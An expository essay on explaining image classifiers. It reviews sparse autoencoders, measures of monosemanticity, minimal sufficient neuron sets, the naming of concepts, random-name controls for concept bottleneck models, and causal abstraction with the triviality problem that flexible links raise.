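The larger dictionary is meant to produce features that each respond to one kind of thing, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure this. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* uses semantic consistency, the share of a feature's activating pictures that belong to the most common class among them. Consistency improved when training gave more weight to reconstructing coordinates that were already consistent. But this measure favours features that duplicate the class labels. A feature that responded to stripes on zebras, tigers and deckchairs would score worse than one that responded only to zebras, although the stripe feature is the emergent concept and probably the better explanation.

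In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) score features without class labels. Their MonoSemanticity score uses an image encoder to measure how similar the pictures that most strongly activate a feature are to one another. They found that sparse autoencoders raise the score, mainly because few entries are active and the dictionary is large. A large study with people confirmed that the score broadly matches human judgement. *Beyond the Hard Budget* uses the score as its main measure of interpretability.

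However, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the score depends strongly on which encoder is used to measure similarity. Some encoders, like ProtoPNet, produce vectors that all point in roughly the same direction, which inflates the score. If an encoder gives a cat and a car a cosine similarity of 0.9, a feature that responds to both will score nearly as high as one that responds only to cats. We can still compare two autoencoders if we score them with the same encoder, but a high score by itself means little.

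### Whether a second run finds the same features

If the dictionary lists the features that the network uses, training the autoencoder again should produce roughly the same list. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. For an autoencoder on DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, the average similarity between dictionaries was about 0.5 on a cosine scale where 1 means identical. This could mean that half the entries recur exactly and the others not at all, or that every entry recurs only roughly. Either way, two analysts could explain the same network using different features, even if their dictionaries reconstructed its feature vectors equally well.

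Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy that ties dictionary entries to averages of real feature vectors, and reported much better stability. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes this result. In the original experiments, every run started from the same dictionary, computed by k-means, so the distance between runs was zero before training began. When the runs started from different dictionaries, the remedy had no advantage. This objection seems decisive for the setting tested, because runs that start in the same place can end close together even if the method did nothing to cause it. A fair test has to start runs from different dictionaries and measure whether they converge.

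### What happens when someone changes a feature

A feature could respond to a single concept and be stable without affecting the network's output. The direct test is to raise or lower the feature and see how the output changes. Pach and colleagues did this in models that take in pictures and produce text, and used the features to steer the text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features can also reliably steer the pictures produced by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. These results show that some features have predictable effects on generated text and images, but they don't show how features affect a classifier's class scores.

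For a classifier that ends in an average and a linear layer, deleting entry j from the averaged feature vector lowers the score of class c by exactly z_j (d_j · c), where z_j is the entry's amount, d_j is its direction, and c is the class vector. In the toy classifier, if "striped" has direction (1, 0, 0) and amount 1.5, deleting it lowers the zebra score by 3 and raises the horse score by 1.5. Unlike a TCAV score, this measures the contribution of the amount present in the image. But it doesn't prove that (1, 0, 0) means stripes. The part of the feature vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may also contribute to the score, so an explanation should report that part too.

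### Minimal sets that are not small

Even if every feature had a clear name, an explanation would have to select the ones that mattered. OPTIMUS-Prime, the method with which Hoarau and colleagues find minimal sufficient sets of coordinates, does this by proof. If every neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, the winning class's lead over a rival class k in the worst case is

Γ_k(S) = δ + Σ_(q in S) x_q Δ_q + Σ_(q not in S) min(0, Δ_q).

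Here S is the set of neurons fixed at their actual values x_q, Δ_q is the winning class's weight for neuron q minus the rival's, and δ is the difference between the two classes' constants. S is sufficient if the lead is positive for every rival.

The method was tested on a network with 512 neurons that tells cats, dogs and birds apart. The minimal sets contained 354 neurons on average with the most careful rule for choosing which neuron to remove next, 372 with a faster rule, and 434 when neurons were removed in numerical order. The sets found to explain why the network classified a picture as, for example, a cat therefore contained more than two-thirds of the neurons on average. A set is minimal if no neuron can be dropped from it, so a different, much smaller set may still exist.

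The sets are so large because the guarantee covers every combination of values, including those no photograph would produce. They also have to include neurons with low values. If a high value on some neuron would favour "dog", a proof of another class may need to state that the neuron's value is close to zero. A sparse dictionary wouldn't necessarily help, because a proof that a picture shows a zebra might still have to list thousands of absent features that could have favoured another class. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people can use at most 32 concepts, so these sets are too large for a person to use, although a program that checks the network can use them.

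### Splitting a mixed feature

In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) start with QPM, a classifier whose last layer people can follow. QPM has fewer features than classes, assigns each class at most five features, and adds up their values to get the class score. Several classes have to share each feature, which encourages features for shared traits, such as "hooked beak". But many features still mix unrelated things. When the researchers trained QPM on 200 bird species and 196 types of car together, many of its 50 features were used for both birds and cars.

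MonoQPM splits each feature separately.

1. It collects the correctly classified training pictures from the classes that use the feature.
2. For each picture, it records how much of each channel in the earlier layers is active, and compresses this record to a single number that separates the classes as well as possible.
3. It fits different numbers of bell-shaped clusters to these numbers and keeps the number of clusters m with the lowest value of

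   BIC(m) = (3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L,

   where n is the number of pictures and L measures how well the clusters fit. The first term penalises extra clusters.
4. Each cluster counts as a concept. A class joins a concept if its pictures' average probability of belonging to that cluster is at least half of an even share. With two clusters, the requirement is 25%, so a class can join both.

On average, this gave 2.6 concepts per feature for birds, 2.4 for cars and 4.9 for ImageNet. In the mixed set, the method separated the birds from the cars perfectly in all three types of convolutional network tested, without information about which classes were birds. This is a useful but easy check, because birds and cars share almost nothing except colours. Separating a sparrow's features from a finch's would be much harder.

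The researchers tested whether splitting mixed features helps with real data by using prediction sets, which are lists of classes long enough to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. A mixed feature raises the scores of classes unrelated to the picture, which lengthens the lists. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's lists were 66% as long as the original model's when both contained the right class 88% of the time. On birds and cars together, however, a simple baseline that only groups classes with similar class vectors shortened the lists about as much as MonoQPM did. Shorter lists therefore don't show that the method has found visual concepts.

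Another problem with MonoQPM is that its explanation of a decision depends partly on the decision itself. To decide which of a feature's concepts is present in a new picture, it finds the highest-scoring class that uses the feature and picks a concept assigned to that class. Suppose zebras and vans share a feature that mixes stripes with wheels. If the zebra score is higher than the van score, MonoQPM reports stripes. A user who reads "zebra, because of the stripes" would assume that the model detected stripes before it chose a class, but it reported stripes partly because zebra had the higher score. Splitting a feature into concepts may describe the training pictures well and still add little to the explanation of a single decision.

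### Giving a feature its name

All these methods produce vectors, clusters or numbered neurons, which become interpretable parameters only when someone decides what they respond to, usually by looking at the pictures that activate them most. Hoarau and colleagues explicitly leave this step to the user.

People agree much more about which pictures belong together than about what to call them. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six pieces of pictures and asked which one didn't belong. They answered correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for human-labelled concepts. But when participants described each ACE concept in one word, only 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names lead to different predictions, because a person photographed from behind has no visible face.

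Network Dissection's labels can differ from those of human annotators. It labelled one AlexNet neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where a person had written "windows". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that its labels can also change when it uses a different set of labelled pictures.

Räz traces these errors to two old problems in philosophy. The first, Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem, is that the best explanation on a list may be false if the true one isn't on it. If Broden has no label for what a neuron detects, Network Dissection will give the neuron the nearest wrong label or none. Letting people choose any words avoids this problem but raises the second, W. V. Quine's "indeterminacy of reference", because the same examples fit many meanings. Räz says that where we see an aeroplane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal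 bars.

If a feature's top pictures all show zebras on grass, looking at more of them won't reveal whether it responds to the stripes or the grass. Its weaker responses would be more informative, since a feature that also responds weakly to striped shirts probably doesn't detect grass. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial pictures. The analyst would write down a prediction from each proposed name and test it. If "crosswalk" is the right name for a neuron, for example, the neuron shouldn't respond to window blinds.

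### Correct about the network but unreadable to people

Some features may have no name. Räz allows that what a network represents may be inaccessible to people, in which case it doesn't correspond to a concept in his sense. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that with 1,000 classes and only 50 features, each feature serves about 100 classes, and people are unlikely to have a word for what those classes have in common. They also warn against choosing names by how close they are in language. A feature that responds to black and brown things might look like a detector for "dark", but if the network treats the two colours differently, splitting the feature should improve the network's predictions.

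The best-known evidence that networks use patterns people can't see comes from Ilyas and colleagues (2019). Norrenbrock and colleagues cite their work for the claim that networks use features fundamentally different from ours. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures too slightly for people to notice, but enough that a network classified, say, a dog as a cat. They labelled each altered picture with the wrong class, "cat" in this case, and trained a new network only on these pictures. The training set looked mislabelled to people, but the new network classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance. It must have learned patterns from the alterations that also occur in real photographs and help to predict their class.

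In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran showed that some alterations fool a network without containing anything a new network can learn from, so they look more like plain errors. Räz similarly notes that these cases may involve useful patterns, artefacts or a failure to represent anything. Invisible patterns therefore don't explain every such alteration, but the original result still holds because it requires only some of the patterns to be predictive.

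An explanation could be entirely faithful to the network even if it cited a pattern that people cannot recognise. We might isolate the pattern's direction, measure how many points it adds to the cat score and show that removing it changes the classification. The pattern would still not be an interpretable parameter, because people reading the explanation could never tell whether a new picture contained it. PCA directions are a milder case, since they reproduce the network's outputs best but people struggle to recognise them.

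Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, try to measure how much of a network is unreadable in this way. They express its feature vectors as amounts of chosen concepts, train a linear classifier on those amounts alone, and divide its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the full feature vectors. If the full vectors give 80% accuracy and the concepts give 60%, the ratio is 75%. They repeat this as they remove more and more concepts, then combine the ratios into one score. More accurate networks tended to score higher, so they conclude that accuracy and interpretability are positively correlated.

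That conclusion assumes that whatever the concepts capture is readable and whatever they miss is not. In three of the four collections, a concept is just an image patch or a group of patches, and nobody has to recognise what the patches share. In the fourth, a language model supplied the words (4,751 for ImageNet), but graded amounts of so many concepts could carry information unrelated to their names, as in a concept bottleneck model. The concepts may also miss things that people could name but the list left out. The score also starts high early in training, when the network has learned very little, because both accuracies are low.

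A feature without a name can sometimes become interpretable, because people can learn to recognise new units. Radiologists, for example, learn to see some signs of disease that they couldn't see as students. If people can study a feature's examples and then reliably sort new pictures into those that activate it and those that don't, they have learned to recognise the unit, even if they don't yet have a word for it. This training would fail for Ilyas and colleagues' patterns, because the altered and unaltered pictures look the same to us and only an instrument could tell them apart.

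## When an explanation says almost nothing

An explanation that cites an invisible pattern can be right about the network and still be useless to a reader. An explanation can also use familiar words and numbers that match the network's output exactly, yet be trivial because it would have fit equally well whatever the network had learned. To check for this, we can imagine that the network had learned to recognise zebras by the grass they stand on. If "zebra, because of its stripes" would still fit, it isn't evidence that the network uses stripes.

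Four things can make an explanation of an image classifier trivial:

- The unit is too close to the output, as in "zebra, because the zebra score was highest".
- There are so many units that some weighted sum of them fits anything the network might compute.
- The names do no work, so any other words would have given the same result.
- The link is so flexible that it can find the unit in any network.

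Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose standards that trivial explanations fail. They want an explanation to be falsifiable and its steps to match those inside the network, not just produce the same outputs. They also connect understanding with compression, because a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and can predict new ones. Being short isn't enough, though, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

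### Pizza, violin and Tuesday

We can build a numerically perfect explanation out of nonsense. Take the directions (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which served earlier as arbitrary stand-ins for "striped", "maned" and "grassy", and call them "pizza", "violin" and "Tuesday". The zebra photograph still scores 2.5, 1.5 and 2 on them. To find the weights, we look for numbers a, b and c that combine the three directions into the zebra class vector:

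a(1, 1, 0) + b(0, 1, 1) + c(1, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 0).

This requires a + c = 2, a + b = 1 and b + c = 0, so the weights are 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and they give the zebra score of 4 exactly. This explanation attributes the zebra score mainly to the photograph's resemblance to pizza.

The weights work for every other photograph too, because they rebuild the class vector itself. The same method would work if the network had learned something different. If a network used only the third coordinate to recognise zebras, with the class vector (0, 0, 5), the weights −2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 would reproduce all of its zebra scores.

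The general result takes one line of algebra. Let h be a feature vector with n entries, v a class vector, and W a matrix whose rows are n directions. The concept scores are Wh. If the directions are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, W has an inverse, and

v · h = ((Wᵀ)⁻¹v) · (Wh).

The class score is written as a weighted sum of concept scores, each computed from one direction in feature space. If the feature vector has n entries, any n independent directions can reproduce every class score for every picture. Directions drawn at random are almost always independent, so n random directions will almost always be enough.

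With fewer directions, we usually can't match the class vectors exactly, but the approximation can still be good enough to give the same answer. Using only pizza and violin, the closest approximations to the two class vectors give our photograph scores of 3.67 for zebra and 1.67 for horse, so the answer is still "zebra". One direction is enough if we choose it well. The zebra vector minus the horse vector is (3, −1, −1), and its dot product with any picture's feature vector is the gap between the two class scores. If we call that direction "pizza", we can explain every decision with one word, but only because "pizza" now means "zebra rather than horse".

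### Random words in place of concept names

Researchers can test whether concept names matter by replacing them with meaningless ones. They have to do this before a program uses the names to label pictures or compute concept scores, because renaming the concepts of a finished model changes only the names it prints.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results of this kind. An Yan and colleagues in 2023 and Chenming Shang and colleagues in 2024 reported that random words could match the accuracy of concepts chosen by people or language models, once there were about half as many words as coordinates in the feature vector. Half is probably enough because the feature vectors of real pictures vary mostly along fewer directions than they have coordinates. Divyansh Srivastava and colleagues showed in 2024 that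 even a concept layer with untrained weights could recover the original network's accuracy if it had roughly as many concepts as the feature vector had coordinates.

Random words work because image-text models such as CLIP compute a vector even for gibberish, and a classifier can use that vector as well as any other arbitrary direction. Tapli and colleagues tried strings of 5 to 14 random letters and, separately, terms from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. With either list, a bottleneck made of two linear stages correctly classified more than 85% of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, and its explanations included concepts such as "jurisprudentes".

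With the nonlinear step that Tapli and colleagues recommend, replacing relevant concepts with random strings reduced accuracy by roughly 25 points, from about 85% to about 60%. Guessing gives 1% on this task, so most of the model's accuracy did not depend on having sensible names.

They also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training. For each picture, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts, convert the scores to probabilities and compute the entropy. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out, and its maximum is ln 100, or about 4.605.

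| Concept list | ImageNet, 100 classes | Bird species | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

The check works well for everyday objects and scenes, but on birds, attributes people had written for the purpose scored only slightly better than a list about Roman law. The check could therefore easily reject a good list for a specialised subject.

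### One or two meaningless names

In one of these tests, on the 200 bird species, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the program that labelled the pictures more likely to find the concept in some of them.

One test used VLG-CBM, a model whose training pictures are labelled by a detector. Before labelling starts, VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes, and the detector looks for the concept only in pictures of those classes. With random concept names such as "bird pizza", the model came close to the original network's accuracy of 76.7% while using only one or two concepts per decision. If "bird pizza" is assigned only to the crow class, only pictures of crows can get that label, so the model learns to detect "bird pizza" by recognising crows. The explanation "crow, because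 of bird pizza" then means little more than that the model recognised a crow.

When the detector instead looked for every concept in every picture, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names. Real names now did slightly better than random ones when explanations were short. So the way a program assigns labels can make an explanation trivial even when the list of concepts is sensible.

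De Santis and colleagues also tested their own method, M-CBM, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in a trained network and GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, to name them. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 pictures for each name, and a new bottleneck learns from these labels. On birds, real names beat random ones when three to five concepts accounted for nearly all of a decision. With ten or more, random names did about as well. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models with random words remain far more accurate than chance. This may be because a labeller who consistently finds "bird pizza" in round orange birds has sorted the pictures usefully, even though the name is absurd.

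The gap between real and random names is therefore more informative than the accuracy of either model alone. But a gap shows only that the real names improved accuracy, not that they are correct. "Striped" could easily give higher accuracy than "pizza" even if the resulting concept score mostly tracked grass. Labels from GPT-4.1 are also imperfect. When it labelled bird attributes in 25 pictures at once, with the help of examples, it agreed with existing human labels 69.5% of the time. De Santis and colleagues caution that the human labels are noisy too.

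They tested whether GPT-4.1 bases its labels on the attribute's name rather than the example pictures by replacing five of the 25 examples with pictures of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of decoys showing that other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary pictures without the named one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that GPT-4.1 relied mainly on the name. But with only 293 decoys, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

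A random-name test doesn't work when someone names a feature only after finding it, because the name then has no influence on the feature. Such a name has to help people predict which new pictures will activate the feature. Another model in the comparison, DN-CBM, names each CLIP feature with the nearest word in CLIP's text space. It attributed one correct melanoma diagnosis to "magnesium" and "ted". The features may be real, but a doctor couldn't use those words to predict anything about another lesion.

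### Capping the number of concepts

If a long list of concepts can fit anything, we can limit how many a decision may use. Srivastava and colleagues count the nonzero weights per class. For each picture and class, De Santis and colleagues instead multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest products it takes to reach 95% of the total. The average of these counts is the *number of contributing concepts*. The products for the nonsense explanation of our zebra photograph are as follows.

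| Class | Pizza | Violin | Tuesday | Concepts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 3.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The average is 2.5. A cap of one or two would rule out this explanation, because rebuilding a class vector exactly from arbitrary directions normally takes most of the directions. In a network with 512 coordinates, five arbitrary directions would rarely come close to rebuilding the vector.

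A cap on the number of concepts per decision doesn't limit the size of the whole vocabulary. M-CBM's model for ImageNet has 2,648 concepts, while the network underneath has only 2,048 coordinates, so without a cap even random directions could reproduce every score. With a cap of five, 2,572 of the concepts still have nonzero weights. A larger vocabulary also makes it easier to find five directions that happen to fit, so analysts should report its size as well as the cap.

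The cap reduces M-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet, which is 72.2% compared with 76.2% for the original network. That loss seems acceptable, especially since people struggle to use long lists. But a cap doesn't rule out a unit that is too close to the output. VLG-CBM with random names needed only one or two concepts per decision, so it would fall under almost any cap.

Short explanations can also consist mostly of absent concepts. After the detector had searched every picture for every concept, VLG-CBM correctly identified a photograph of a great grey shrike. The four largest contributions to that prediction came from the absence of red shoulders, a stocky body, a large black spider and a small blue-green body. Nearly every bird photograph lacks a large black spider, so its absence explains very little about why VLG-CBM identified this bird as a shrike.

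### Swapping parts of two pictures

A stricter test is to change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This is informative only if the explanation could turn out to be wrong. If we set "pizza" to 0 in our zebra photograph, the zebra score drops from 4 to 0.25 while the horse score stays at 1, so the answer becomes "horse". We could have calculated this result from the weights alone, so it doesn't prove that pizza mattered.

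De Santis and colleagues give an example with the same limitation. Their model misdiagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, partly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero corrected the diagnosis. This shows that the final layer relied on the score, but not that the score measures what its name describes, since the correction would have worked under any name.

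*Causal abstraction* is a harder test. It treats an explanation as a small algorithm with named steps and checks whether the network behaves as if it were carrying out those steps. Suppose the algorithm first decides whether the animal is striped, then answers "zebra" if it is and "horse" if it isn't. We think the first coordinate carries the answer to the first step. To test this, we take a horse photograph with the average feature vector (0.2, 2, 1.5), which scores 2.4 for zebra and 5.3 for horse, and swap its first coordinate with the zebra photograph's.

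| Photograph after the exchange | Feature vector | Zebra score | Horse score | Answer the algorithm gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, with the horse's first coordinate | (0.2, 1, 0.5) | 1.4 | 2.3 | Horse |
| Horse, with the zebra's first coordinate | (1.5, 2, 1.5) | 5 | 4 | Zebra |

The network's output matches the algorithm's both times. Now suppose someone claims that the pizza score represents "striped". If we replace the zebra photograph's pizza score with the horse photograph's 2.2 and leave its violin and Tuesday scores unchanged, the zebra score falls only to 3.55. The network still outputs "zebra", while the algorithm outputs "horse". The exchange shows that linking the pizza score to "striped" is wrong, even though that link reproduced every class score perfectly.

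*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of exchanges on which the network and the algorithm agree. It tests the link between the two, but not whether a coordinate's name is accurate, so it wouldn't reveal that the first coordinate really responded to dry grass.

### A link that can fit any algorithm

In this example, the link was a single coordinate. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if the link can be any function φ that recodes a layer's state into new coordinates, as long as the recoding can be undone. They recode the states for two inputs, exchange some of the new coordinates, undo the recoding and run the rest of the network. They train φ so that the network's answers after these exchanges match the algorithm's.

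Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, some φ achieves perfect agreement between any network and any algorithm for the task:

1. The possible inputs are countable. This holds for images, since each pixel has finitely many values.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
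5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is possible because φ can work like an enormous lookup table. Each picture has its own state, so φ can identify the picture, compute the result of the algorithm's first step, and store it in a chosen coordinate. After an exchange, the reverse recoding can pick a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. φ and the reverse recoding then carry out the algorithm, while the network only has to keep the pictures distinct and turn states into answers.

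The toy classifier breaks the second assumption, because moving its four patches around leaves the average unchanged. Real classifiers are closer to satisfying it, since a patch's feature vector usually depends on its neighbours. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, it almost surely holds for untrained transformers, and argue that trained networks approximate it well. The theorem therefore seems relevant to image classifiers, although the paper's experiments used other tasks.

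In one experiment, a small network took four short lists of numbers as input. Its task was to detect whether the first two lists and the last two were both matching pairs, or neither was. With a flexible link, a network with random weights agreed with an algorithm for this task on more than 80% of exchanges, compared with 50% for guessing. In the trained network, a linear link worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but a flexible link worked almost perfectly at every layer. A researcher who used only the linear link might have concluded that the third layer no longer kept the steps separate.

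The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and the correct answer was the recipient's name. Flexible links reached 100% agreement with untrained models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the network solves the task. The experiments therefore suggest that the problem is wider than the theorem implies, although they don't show how complex a link would have to be to reach the same agreement with an untrained image classifier.

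Some links failed. One algorithm for the number lists copied the first list in its first step, and agreement with this algorithm stayed near 50% for every link used. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible links were too small for it. In the language task, a link trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with different names, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general step in the network.

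### Linear links and untrained networks

The theorem doesn't cover linear links, so the obvious reply is to allow only those. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, agreement through a linear link rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. A link should behave this way if it depends on what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues say the result inclines them toward linear links, but they can't formally justify this. But linear links sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so even a linear link may learn part of the task by itself.

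A linear link alone doesn't prevent a trivial explanation, since the links for pizza, violin and Tuesday are all linear. They fit well because we required only that they give the right class scores. The exchange test then refuted the claim that the pizza score carried "striped". Linear links and interventions therefore work best together.

Researchers who allow only linear links can also miss information that a network does store. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which store the symbols in a way no linear link can separate. They know of no similar case in a large pretrained language model. But if an image classifier stored "striped" like this, researchers using a linear test might wrongly conclude that it had no such concept.

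Any limit on a link's complexity is a compromise, because there is no obvious point at which a link becomes too complex. In the same Pythia model, a link with eight layers agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm both before training began and at every stage of it. Links with one or two layers reached perfect agreement only as training advanced. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers argued for years, without settling the question, about how complex a classifier to use to detect concepts in feature vectors.

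Researchers can avoid choosing a fixed limit by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If a link works equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the network learned. This control resembles the random-name test, since both replace only the part that is supposed to matter with a meaningless substitute. It would also be easy to use with concept vectors. A researcher could train one classifier to detect "striped" from the trained network's feature vectors and another from the untrained network's. If the first were 90% accurate and the second 85%, most of the success would come from information in the pictures that even an untrained network preserves, and only the remaining five points could be evidence of learning.

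### Does a rock run programs?

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier. According to an early theory, a physical system runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes it trivial to claim that a system runs a program. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different states. If we label them A, B and A, the rock has "run" a program that goes from A to B and back to A. Our labels alone create the match, just as a flexible link does.

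David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the system's parts must correspond to parts of the program and that their causal relations must match, including in circumstances that didn't occur. Our labels for the rock don't specify what it would have done with a different input. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument, because a sufficiently free link passes causal tests of this kind too.

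In another way, the theorem is weaker than Putnam's and Searle's claims. The rock didn't have to accomplish anything, whereas the network must already give the right answers, and the link can't reinterpret its inputs or outputs. A classifier's ability to recognise zebras is therefore still a substantial fact, and only the claim that it reaches the answer through a particular series of steps becomes trivial.

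### What a good explanation has to predict

In defending causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted links, nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. They think this is a useful minimal definition of implementation, because each link specifies how to change the network's state to get the outcome the algorithm gives. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. A good explanation should also predict how the network will handle new inputs, or what it will do after further training.

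One example is a circuit that receives two pairs of objects and reports whether both pairs match or neither does. The circuit works out whether the first pair matches, but gets its final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair separately. An elaborate link between the explanation and the circuit can still appear to find that missing step by deriving it from the final answer, because the second pair matches exactly when the result for the first pair and the final answer are both yes or both no. An explanation of an image classifier does something similar if it infers "striped" partly from the classifier's final answer of "zebra".

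They think we can tell such a step from a real one by trying unfamiliar inputs. If a child has learned to compare shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, she should also succeed with arrows once she can tell up from down. Likewise, a link found with one set of names should work with others, but the flexible links for Pythia failed this test. Ordinary test data may not be enough, since the same links did well on new sentences with familiar names. The new inputs have to differ in a way that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right.

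This seems the best available answer to the triviality problem, but Geiger and colleagues understate the problem. They write that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the links that the theorem guarantees. That was true for the algorithm that copied the first list and for names the link had not seen, but in the other main experiments the learned links succeeded even on untrained networks. Researchers therefore can't rely on trivial links being hard to find.

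An explanation of a classifier's answer for a single photograph should also let us predict something. Someone who says that a classifier answered "zebra" because of the stripes should expect its confidence to fall if we paint over them, and should expect it to be more likely to answer "zebra" for a horse in a striped blanket. We can test both predictions without knowing anything about the link. The pizza explanation gives us nothing to test, because nobody knows what a more pizza-like horse would look like.
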